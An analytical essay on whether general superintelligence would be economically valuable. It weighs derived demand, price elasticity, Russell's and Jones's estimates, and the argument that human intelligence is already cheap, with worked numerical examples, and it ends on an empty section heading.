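# The economic value of general superintelligence, and whether there is demand for it

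## What it means to demand general intelligence

A general superintelligence is an artificial system, so far hypothetical, that would far exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated how to build one and how dangerous it would be. Another question is how much it would be worth and whether people would pay for what it could do. On one view, its value would obviously exceed that of any earlier invention, because a machine that out-thinks people at everything could supply nearly everything they want now or will come to want.

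In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he names disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. He reasons that it would do science and engineering better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. It would therefore quickly develop the technologies people can already foresee, along with others they cannot, which would in turn solve these problems. His account of ending disease and poverty assumes that the superintelligence already has advanced nanotechnology. He also stresses that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, so it would meet human wants only if its builders had given it goals that include doing so, a condition that discussions of its economic value mostly take for granted.

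Some people who doubt the claim argue that general intelligence is already abundant. The world has billions of generally intelligent people, many of them cheap to hire and many short of work, so buyers who wanted more intelligence could have bought it long ago. This argument depends on whether a far better intellect is more of the same good or a different good.

Others reply that buyers want particular results, and that a system built or tuned for one result will deliver it better or more cheaply. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system with a finite energy budget does better by concentrating on a limited set of tasks than by trying to cover them all. They add that users will neglect models that are too costly or too unreliable in the fields that matter to them. They accept that AI can be enormously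 useful but doubt that its usefulness comes from generality.

A third group points to wants that more intelligence would not satisfy, or would satisfy only up to a point. Some wants are for human beings, as when a patient wants a person at the bedside. Others are for positional goods, which people value for the rank they give their owner and which, by their nature, not everyone can have more of. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists care, human attention and positional goods among the things that may stay scarce after machines have made reasoning and design plentiful. Other wants run out, because marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, tends to shrink as people consume more. Satiation weakens the claim in a different way, because a machine might supply every meal and film a person could ask for, which would meet the want and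 leave in doubt only how much the next unit is worth.

Bostrom's picture of the good life with a superintelligence includes playing games and relating to other people. The superintelligence could build the setting, but people would still need each other for company.

### Superintelligence, AGI and a definition with value inside it

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has stayed fairly stable. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to wisdom and dealing with others. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the 2014 wording, which is nearly the same and describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify because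 it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as single intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes institutions, but this is a choice of terminology that doesn't settle the economic question. A drug is equally useful to a hospital whether a single mind or a company with nine thousand employees designed it. Someone who thinks intelligence is already plentiful can accept Bostrom's definition and still say that firms and universities deliver much of what a superintelligence would.

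Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It roughly means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Authors disagree about the details, and several define it through the labour market. Goldfeder and colleagues trace this approach to the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later conceded that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most people work in. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

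Under the Charter's definition, a system counts as AGI only once it outperforms people at economically valuable work. Any AGI would therefore be economically valuable by definition, but the definition doesn't establish how much it would be worth. Suppose firms pay bookkeepers 100 a day and a machine then does the same books for 1. The work was valuable when the machine qualified as AGI, but a seller who multiplied the old wage by the number of bookkeepers would badly overestimate his revenue. The definition also covers only work that has a market. It excludes unpaid care in the home, as well as results that nobody can yet produce, to which Bostrom attributes much of the benefit. Goldfeder and colleagues separately object that nobody could check whether a system meets the definition without testing it against an ever-growing set of tasks.

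In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the company's mission without defining AGI. He first describes the product by its generality, as "truly general AI" to be put into as many hands as possible. He then describes it by its results, as buyers tend to, saying that it should let users accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks".

### Derived demand

Almost nobody buys intelligence for its own sake. Employers advertise for an accountant or a welder and hardly ever for a generally intelligent person, although general intelligence is a good part of what they get. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that buyers want an input, such as labour or computing, only because they want what it produces. Electricity is the clearest example. Households buy it for light, heat and refrigeration, and power companies still do very well by selling it.

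Altman has drawn the same comparison. According to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, he told an infrastructure conference in Washington in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence on a meter, as they buy electricity or water, and "use it for whatever they want to use it for". He was describing derived demand. But his company sells the product, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out that he was on stage with a member of OpenAI's board, so his forecast is weak evidence that the demand will come.

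The absence of a market in "general intelligence" proves very little about demand for it. In a short section on the demand for superintelligence, Bostrom's 1998 paper lists only results that people or governments want: better drugs, relief from boring or dangerous jobs, entertainment and military advantage. He concludes that people will keep moving towards superintelligence because every step brings large payoffs. This is a decent argument that people will pay for better machines, but a weaker one that they will pay for general ones, because a separate specialised system could in principle provide each item on his list.

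Some observations would tell us more:

- Buyers pay extra for a general system when a specialised one does the same job equally well. The extra is what generality is worth to them.
- Buyers use more capability when they can have it at the same price. If they leave it idle, more intelligence has little to add to that task.
- Buyers go on paying a person after a machine has become better at the job. Then they wanted something besides the result.
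- Buyers who lose access pay heavily to get it back, or stop working.

There is some evidence on the second of these, though it is hard to separate from the effect of price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how businesses and developers use large language models, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Providers on OpenRouter charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. In late 2025, the average score on the study's index of model intelligence was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. The best model scored above 0.7, but 90 per cent of all tokens came from models at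 or below about 0.6. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the extra intelligence is not worth the extra price.

That inference seems right for the tasks in the data, and it gives some support to the view that buyers want results and stop paying for improvements once a system is good enough. But the best models also cost more, so the data do not show that translators would refuse a better model at the same price. The data also cover only tasks that existing models can do. A buyer's desire for a cure for Alzheimer's disease will not appear in token sales until some model can help find one, and the claim about superintelligence depends heavily on such desires.

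### Value, price and revenue

People can depend on something completely and pay very little for it, as with water. Suppose a household would pay 1,000 a month for a first unit of water to drink, 100 for a second for washing, 10 for a third for the garden, and 1 for a fourth to rinse the car. At a price of 1 per unit, it buys all four. They are worth 1,111 to the household, but it pays only 4, because the price reflects only the last and least important use. The other 1,107 is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The supplier's revenue is therefore 4, which understates the value of the water by a factor of nearly 300.

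If a single owner held all the water and had to charge one price, he would earn the most by charging 1,000 and selling one unit. Revenue would rise 250-fold, but the household would lose its washing water and its garden and keep no surplus. The total value of the water in use would fall from 1,111 to 1,000.

Revenue is a poor guide to the total value of intelligent machines because it could understate or overstate that value. Bostrom notes that once the first artificial mind exists, another copy would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. If several competing firms owned such minds, they would tend to push the price down towards the cost of the computing. Ruan makes the general point that the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero while its benefit is immense, and that a scarce or monopolised input may command a high price while leaving people worse off.

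A low price is compatible with either very high or very low total value, so it doesn't by itself support the enthusiasts' case. We know water is very valuable because droughts have shown what people will do to get it. There is no similar evidence for superintelligence, because nobody has ever had one and lost it. Any estimate of its total value has to assume how buyers would respond to prices and results that have not yet been observed in any market.

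### Price elasticity

If machines make intelligence much cheaper, whether buyers then spend more on it or less depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity ε stays the same at every price, the quantity is

Q = A × P^(−ε)

where P is the price and A is a constant that fixes the size of the market. Spending is price times quantity, or A × P^(1−ε). When ε is below one, a price cut reduces total spending. When ε is above one, it increases it.

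Take a market that buys 100 units at a price of 10, so that spending is 1,000, and let the price fall to 1.

| Elasticity | Units bought at price 1 | Spending at price 1 | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 316 | 1,368 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,303 |
| 1.5 | 3,162 | 3,162 | 4,325 |

If the price falls by 90 per cent, from 10 to 1, and elasticity is 0.5, the quantity sold rises to about 3.2 times its original level (the square root of 10) and spending falls to about a third. If elasticity is 1.5, the quantity rises to about 32 times its original level and spending roughly triples. The percentages compound, so getting from 10 to 1 takes about 229 successive cuts of one per cent. Multiplying the 90 per cent price cut by 0.5 ignores this compounding and wrongly predicts only 45 per cent more sales.

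The last column gives the area under the demand curve between the two prices. Buyers gain in every row, including the first, where sellers lose two thirds of their revenue. So cheap intelligence may shrink the AI industry while enriching the public.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, and they call the estimate preliminary. Their most credible method uses day-to-day price differences between providers that host the same model, but they say they cannot fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise the quantity about 12.6 times and spending by about a quarter. But this figure describes one model at one provider. Some of the response presumably comes from customers switching hosts, which adds nothing to the market's total, so the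 elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that cheaper tokens set off a Jevons effect in the short run. The effect is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Over a longer period, it is harder to tell how demand responds to price. The price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price paid per token barely changed because buyers kept switching to better models. Business spending on this kind of access grew over the same period. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Demirer and colleagues cite, estimates that it more than doubled in the first half of 2025. That growth reflects better products and new customers as well as lower prices, so it can't be used on its own to estimate an elasticity.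 *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports the thousandfold fall in its abstract but gives no elasticity there.

A long-run elasticity would have to include uses nobody has thought of yet, which raises it. Because the demand is derived, it would also depend on the other inputs and on how easily intelligence can replace them (the elasticity of substitution). A drug company that can design a molecule for almost nothing still has to test it in patients. If trials stay slow and expensive, the company will not want a thousand times as many molecules.

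## Two estimates of what the machine would be worth: I. J. Good and Stuart Russell

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, and it includes a section on the machine's value. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is close to what Bostrom later called superintelligence.

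If people need the machine to survive, almost any price is worth paying. Good's argument about cost is easier to examine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because people can make human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone able to build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost.

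Suppose an engineer costs 100,000 a year and a machine that exactly matches her costs 300,000. Nobody would buy the machine. A machine at 600,000 that designs things no engineer can design might repay its price many times over, and its value can't be estimated from her salary. Good's argument therefore depends on value rising much faster than cost just above the human level. The doubling of cost is a guess about engineering, and it could be badly wrong without weakening the argument much, as long as the extra ability produces results that people couldn't get by hiring more engineers.

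Good had already concluded a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), that the machine would be "cheap at the price". He supposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He based his cost estimate on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, but suspected that it was too high because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons.

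That verdict puts the value above the cost but doesn't include an estimate of the difference. Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought they would have to suggest policies to make up for problems they had caused. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time.

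Good famously called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. In passages collected by organism.earth, he reasons that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo retelling says the machines would go on to meet all human needs. Good's sentence is only about inventing, and people may still have to build, distribute and pay for what the machines invent.

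### Russell's 13.5 quadrillion dollars

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, starts from a similar idea. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that every existing technology is a product of human intelligence, so access to much more intelligence would change civilisation. The dollar estimate attributed to the book assumes only that AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of a rich country, which would raise world output about tenfold.

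In the middle of the 2010s the world produced about 75 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year. Ten times that is 750 trillion, a gain of 675 trillion a year. To turn an endless yearly gain into a single sum, economists divide it by a discount rate, in the same way that investors who want a 5 per cent return will pay 100 for a bond that pays 5 a year for ever. Here the rate is also about 5 per cent:

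675 trillion ÷ 0.05 = 13,500 trillion, or 13.5 quadrillion dollars.

This is 180 years of world output at the old level, or about 1.75 million dollars for each person then alive.

The target in Russell's estimate is a living standard that hundreds of millions of people already have. The estimate therefore leaves out cures for currently incurable diseases and everything else that nobody can yet produce. An AGI with robots to do the physical work might be enough to reach that standard. For these reasons, Russell's figure doesn't measure how much more buyers would pay for a superintelligence than for an AGI.

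Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that by December 2025 Russell was citing a larger figure, 15 quadrillion dollars. It doesn't show how he reached it. Updating his earlier calculation would give even more, because world output has since passed 100 trillion dollars a year, and nine times 100 trillion, divided by 0.05, is 18 quadrillion. He may have rounded up his earlier figure. He could also have got exactly 15 quadrillion by dividing the whole 750 trillion by 0.05 and forgetting to subtract the output the world had anyway.

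Subtracting the growth that would have happened without the machine lowers the estimate only slightly, from 13.5 to about 12.5 quadrillion. At 2 per cent a year, the world would reach ten times its present output in about 116 years anyway, so the machine brings the gain forward rather than creating it. But at a discount rate of 5 per cent, almost nothing that happens a century from now affects the total.

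Delay matters far more. The division assumes that the extra output starts at once, but Russell says that the breakthroughs needed for general-purpose AI are much harder to predict than the progress of existing methods. If the gain starts in 20 years, it is worth 5.1 quadrillion today. By the same arithmetic, getting the machine one year sooner is worth about 640 trillion. This figure is more relevant to a company that would beat its rivals by a year, because without that company the world would still have the machine a year later.

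### Falling prices and the seller's share

"Tenfold output" is also imprecise, because prices change when some goods become plentiful, and the measured increase depends on which prices are used. Suppose an economy spends 50 on things machines can make and 50 on things they can't, and machines multiply the first group by 19 and leave the second unchanged. At the old prices, output has risen tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. But if buyers keep splitting their money evenly between the two groups, the price of machine-made goods falls to a nineteenth of its old level relative to the rest. At the new prices, the old basket would have cost 52.6 and the new one costs 100, so output has risen by a factor of only 1.9.

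Both answers are valid. Statisticians often take their geometric mean, here about 4.4, which exactly measures how much better off buyers are if they always split their money evenly. Russell avoids some of this ambiguity by assuming that everyone gets the whole rich-country basket, including housing and nursing. If machines supply only the goods that are easy to automate, a headline figure of ten could mean that people are about four times better off.

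According to Shortform, Russell calls the sum a "quadrillion dollar magnet" that pulls companies into developing AI faster than is safe. But companies are drawn by their own profit, and the $13.5 quadrillion is a gain to the whole world. If sellers competed hard on price, most of it would be consumer surplus. And many of the people whose lives would improve most are poor, so sellers can't collect from them until their incomes rise.

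Still, one per cent of 13.5 quadrillion dollars is 135 trillion, nearly twice the world's annual output before the gain. AI companies earn far less than that today, but Russell's point about the incentive to race holds even if sellers keep only a small share of the gain.

### What a tenfold rise does for people

A dollar spent on someone's first pair of shoes adds more to their wellbeing than a dollar spent on their fortieth, but dividing dollars by a discount rate counts both equally. Economists use a utility function, a formula that converts consumption *c* into wellbeing, to describe how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Two common choices are ln *c* and −1/*c*. With present consumption set to 1, one unit of wellbeing is what a year's present consumption would add if every dollar of it counted as much as the next dollar does now.

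If every dollar counted the same, a rise in consumption from 1 to 10 would add 9 to wellbeing. With ln *c*, it adds ln 10, or about 2.3. With −1/*c*, wellbeing goes from −1 to −0.1, a gain of 0.9. Any further rise in consumption, however large, would then add less than 0.1, because −1/*c* never reaches zero.

This affects how much more a superintelligence is worth than an AGI. Suppose an AGI brings Russell's tenfold rise and a superintelligence then multiplies consumption by another hundred. With ln *c*, the second step adds 4.6, twice as much as the first. With −1/*c*, the first step adds 0.9 and the second only 0.099, so about 90% of the benefit comes from the AGI. The second curve never quite flattens, so people always want a little more. This is a weaker claim than John Maynard Keynes's suggestion that some needs can be satisfied completely.

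Calculating with average income understates the gain in Russell's scenario, because poorer people gain more. If utility is −1/*c*, a person who rises from a tenth of the average to ten times the average gains 9.9 units, eleven times as much as someone who started at the average. If utility is ln *c*, the poorer person gains twice as much. Someone who already has a rich-country income gains nothing from reaching it. Diminishing marginal utility therefore reduces the value of making comfortable people richer but increases the value of ending poverty, which makes up most of Russell's scenario.

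### Discounting when growth is fast

The 5 per cent discount rate would not stay at 5 per cent either. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and they lend only if the interest rate is high. The Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts the rate at

r = ρ + η × g

where ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing merely because it is in the future; g is the growth rate of consumption; and η (eta) is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one per cent. For ln *c*, η is 1. For −1/*c* it is 2.

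The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this second curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), with η set at 2 and impatience at about 1 per cent a year. If growth is 2 per cent, these values give r = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 per cent, which is Russell's rate. But a world on its way to ten times its present output would be growing faster than 2 per cent. At 10 per cent growth the rule gives 21 per cent, and 675 trillion divided by 0.21 is only 3.2 quadrillion.

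Even this is too simple, because growth at 10 per cent takes about 24 years to reach the tenfold level, and the gain builds up gradually. If growth then stops, adding up the gain year by year, with the Ramsey rule's discount rate for each year, gives about 0.8 quadrillion dollars, a seventeenth of the original figure. The figure falls mostly because, when people are ten times richer and η is 2, an extra dollar adds only a hundredth as much wellbeing as it does now, so a gain of 675 trillion dollars a year counts as 6.75 trillion.

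But 0.8 quadrillion is an underestimate because it values the whole gain at the value of its last dollar, just as the household's water bill understates what the water is worth. That method is correct for a small investment whose returns arrive in a rich future, but not for a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption. The alternative is to add up the wellbeing from the entire rise and discount it only for impatience.

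| How one values a tenfold rise in output | Quadrillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Russell's sum: every dollar alike, gain starts at once, 5 per cent | 13.5 |
| Gain over 24 years, each dollar priced at the last one's value, −1/*c* | 0.8 |
| Gain over 24 years, the whole climb counted, −1/*c* | 6 |
| Gain over 24 years, the whole climb counted, ln *c* | 15 |

The last row exceeds Russell's figure because a discount rate of 1 per cent gives the distant future much more weight and, under ln *c*, the value of an extra dollar falls slowly as people get richer. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 2 per cent would cut the values in both of the last two rows by more than half. I don't see how anyone could narrow this range by studying AI, since the rows differ only in the weight given to a dollar for a richer person and to a year in the future. Russell's figure is within the range and reasonable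 as an order of magnitude, but the estimate is too uncertain to support the ".5".

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Good thought the machine would save humanity, but many researchers now fear it could kill everyone. Jones weighed both possibilities in a 2024 paper, which he summarises in his 2025 paper. He asked what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer.

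US agencies value an average American life at about 10 million dollars when they set safety rules. Jones notes that this is around 180 times yearly consumption per person, which is 56,000 dollars. (Russell's sum also came to 180 years of output, by coincidence.) For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Now offer that person a simplified gamble, in which the machine either multiplies consumption at once or kills everyone. If the rise in consumption adds *G* to the wellbeing of each year, a purely selfish person should accept any risk of death up to

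G ÷ (4.5 + G).

With −1/*c* and a tenfold rise, *G* is 0.9 and the limit is 0.9 ÷ 5.4, or 17 per cent. The table gives the other cases, ignoring impatience.

| Wellbeing from consumption | Tenfold consumption | Unlimited consumption | Tenfold consumption and 40 more years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar alike | 67% | approaches 100% | 83% |
| ln *c* | 34% | approaches 100% | 67% |
| −1/*c* | 17% | 18% | 58% |

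With −1/*c*, a machine that could make people infinitely rich would justify barely more risk than one that made them ten times richer. Extra years of life raise the acceptable risk much further, to 58 per cent (about 50 per cent if one discounts later years at 1 per cent), because eighty years at 5.4 units each come to 432, against 180 for the forty years the person already expects. Jones reports the same pattern from his 2024 paper and calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

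These percentages are high partly because the gamble gives survivors the whole gain immediately and with certainty. It also places no value on future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and have no say in the bet. Finally, it assumes that the choice is between this machine now and no machine ever. Someone who could wait ten years for a safer version should accept much less risk.

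Growing richer makes people more cautious, too. With −1/*c*, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption today, but after consumption rises tenfold, it is worth 54 years at the new, higher level. People would then gain little from more goods and would pay a great deal not to die. Jones concluded in a 2016 paper that as a society gets richer, it may do best to slow or even stop a risky technology.

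In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year of US output per head. But spending on safety may not reduce the risk much. Jones finds that the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent, the size of the risk, and the value of the remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

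In Jones's fuller baseline, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. Spending nothing can be right when the risk is low and the spending ineffective. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although Jones doubts that anyone chose that amount well. His results describe what people should be willing to pay on his assumptions, which may differ from what they would actually pay.

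### Ways round the ceiling

The limit on −1/*c* applies to wellbeing within a year, so living more years can still add to a person's total. Good expected major medical advances every month once machines took over research. If he was right, most of the machine's value to people who are already comfortable could come from medicine. Russell counts only a tenfold rise in output with existing technology, which would lengthen lives much more in poor countries than in rich ones.

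New kinds of goods might also escape it. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics would probably cure today. More of what money could buy in 1836 would have done almost nothing for him, and he would surely have given most of his fortune for a drug that nobody could make. A superintelligence that invented such goods would raise the ceiling rather than move people a little closer to it.

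A defender of the ceiling can answer that *c* should already include new goods, valued at what they are worth to the people who get them. An antibiotic then counts as an enormous rise in consumption, and the limit still holds. But economists use people's choices among existing goods, such as how much they save or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work, to estimate how fast marginal utility falls. Those choices are decent evidence about the value of a second car but very weak evidence about the value of goods that no one has yet been able to buy.

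## The argument that general intelligence is already plentiful and cheap

People who pay wages are buying one kind of general intelligence, so the labour market should hold some evidence about how much more of it they want. In *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, the programmer George3d6 (2019) uses that market to argue that AGI would be close to worthless. He counts every living person as an AGI, for a total of 7,714,576,923, and says that most cost less than two dollars an hour, learn new skills, teach one another and use little energy. He posted the essay in October 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many readers expect AGI to transform the world, and they voted it down to a score of minus eight.

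He argues that few people think a much higher birth rate would do the most to improve the world. If 70 billion people wouldn't be much better than 7 billion, he sees no reason to expect much from artificial brains. He says anyone who thinks more brains would help has to explain why the price of mental work isn't soaring and why hundreds of millions of people with good brains can't find jobs.

George3d6 expects the objection that quality matters more than numbers, and that a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do what millions of ordinary people can't. Good had answered Bowden in much the same way. George3d6 replies that the people with the highest recorded IQs have mostly done little of note. He thinks nearly everyone who achieves great things has a high IQ, but that having the very highest doesn't make someone a great achiever. He argues that breeding people for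 their scores might produce someone with an IQ of 300 who can't tie his shoelaces, and that tuning a machine to an intelligence test would carry the same risk.

His last premise is that progress is limited by tools, resources and time. Bronze Age smiths were clever enough to make steel, but they lacked hot enough furnaces and a trade in iron ore. If Max Planck had been born into a Neolithic band, he might have become a good hunter, and if he had never lived, someone else would have worked out the same physics within a few years. Better batteries and microscopes take thousands of hours of factory time. A superintelligence would also have to test its ideas in the real world, because simulation takes so much computing power that a supercomputer at the time could simulate a single medium-sized gene for only a few nanoseconds. He asks who would provide the resources for those tests, and suggests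 that a business that needs an AGI hire someone in South-East Asia.

### A reply in the comments

One LessWrong reader, answering the essay line by line, wrote that artificial minds could be faster, cheaper, cleverer or better at teamwork than people, and that any one of these advantages would matter on its own. He agreed that adding brains doesn't raise output proportionally, but said it still raises output significantly. He also thought 70 billion people could be better than 7 billion without average wages soaring.

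He partly accepted the point about IQ. A test score is a proxy for intelligence, which is itself a proxy for the ability to change the world, so some people will score very high on one and not on another. But he argued that a proxy can still matter a lot. The speed of a vehicle is only a proxy for journey time, since passengers also have to board and change, but aeroplanes still made crossing the Atlantic much quicker. He expected developers to keep whichever systems got results, whatever their test scores.

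He granted that tools would eventually limit a superintelligence, through the speed of factory robots or DNA synthesis for example, but he thought there was a lot of room for improvement first. He also objected that the argument would count against machine learning, which George3d6 ends by predicting will bring tremendous progress, because machine learning also needs costly tests and scarce hardware and does work that people could do for low pay.

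George3d6 replied that the headcount was only a premise for his later points. He said he expected significant progress from AI, while believers in AGI expected something like a hundred million times as much. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because a machine can be worth far less than its enthusiasts think and still be worth trillions. He can also argue that machine learning is worth paying for because it outperforms people at particular tasks. That argument supports specialised systems, but it gives up the claim that cheap human brains make artificial ones pointless.

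The history of weather forecasting offers a test of the headcount argument. In 1922 the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 people doing sums to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened. Clerks who could do sums were plentiful and cheap, but nobody hired 64,000 of them. After electronic computers made arithmetic much faster and cheaper, national weather services bought it in enormous quantities. The lack of demand for more clerks therefore did not show that the world had all the arithmetic it wanted. The example is evidence only about speed and cost, because a computer that just calculates is much narrower than an AGI.

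### What a low wage measures

The essay's central inference is that since many workers are paid little, minds are worth little. But employers pay roughly what one more worker would add, so wages can be low even when the total value of the work is high, as with the household's water bill. For example, in a region with a fixed amount of farmland, *n* workers might grow 100 × √*n* sacks of grain a year.

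| Workers | Grain (sacks) | What the last worker adds | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

When the workforce in this example grows a hundredfold, the harvest rises tenfold and the wage falls by nine tenths. This answers the dilemma about soaring wages, since each increase in the workforce raises total output while lowering the wage.

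The International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of world output goes to people for their work. That is more than 50 trillion dollars a year for about three and a half billion workers, or around 7 dollars an hour if each works 2,000 hours a year. Rich countries raise this average, so two dollars may be about right for many workers in poor ones. But even if everyone earned only two dollars an hour, employers would spend 14 trillion a year on workers. These totals overstate what buyers spend on intelligence, because some of the money pays for strength, dexterity or company.

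The first machine to do exactly what a labourer on two dollars an hour does, with the same tools and in the same place, would be worth about two dollars an hour. George3d6 is right that nobody should expect a fortune from it. But the wage is a poor guide to the value of a machine that costs two cents an hour, because at that price employers would find uses that they don't bother with now, as weather forecasters did.

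Pay also depends heavily on where people work. The economists Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared workers from poor countries who had moved to the United States with similar workers who had stayed at home, and found that the migrants typically earned several times as much. Moving doesn't change a person's brain, so much of the low pay at home must reflect poor equipment, weak institutions and borders. This supports George3d6's point that minds need tools. It also weakens his evidence that the world has more minds than it can use, because many of those people can't get to places such as Zurich where employers want them, while software can work there without a visa.

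A willing person may also lack the necessary training. A child takes about thirty years to become a surgeon, and her skills are lost when she dies, whereas a developer could copy an artificial surgeon. Almost everyone on the essay's list of AGIs would fail at two of the commenter's examples of well-defined intellectual tasks: making a film that takes 10 million dollars at the box office and picking the best of a thousand shares.

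### What employers pay for rare ability

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered an AI researcher in his twenties about 250 million dollars over four years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 31,000 dollars an hour. Meta could have hired more than 15,000 people for the same money at the essay's rate of two dollars an hour, but it evidently didn't think they would be an adequate substitute.

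Pay like this is poor evidence of how much cleverer one person is than another. Sherwin Rosen showed in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that when one person's work can serve a huge market, a small difference in talent can produce an enormous difference in income, because customers don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one. Part of the 250 million also pays for getting ahead of rivals, which may be worth little to everyone else. But William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. Top pay could therefore be well above or well below what rare ability is worth to the public. It does show that employers treat rare ability as something they can't get by hiring more people of ordinary ability.

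The disappointing careers of people with record IQs don't contradict this. (One of the people George3d6 lists, Terence Tao, won a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics.) If IQ and achievement correlate at 0.5, people with one-in-a-million IQs, about 4.75 standard deviations above average, will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in achievement. This puts them near the top one per cent, a group of tens of millions in a world of nearly eight billion. Most of the greatest achievers will have somewhat lower IQs, because so many more people have IQs in that range.

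A better test compares very able people with extremely able ones. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Kimberley Robertson and colleagues, 2010) does this using American studies that followed people in the top one per cent of mathematical ability from early adolescence. Even within this group, those who scored higher at about 13 were more likely to earn science doctorates, patents and high incomes. This suggests that greater ability continues to bring benefits at the top of the human range, but it doesn't show how quickly those benefits diminish beyond it.

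### More minds and more ideas

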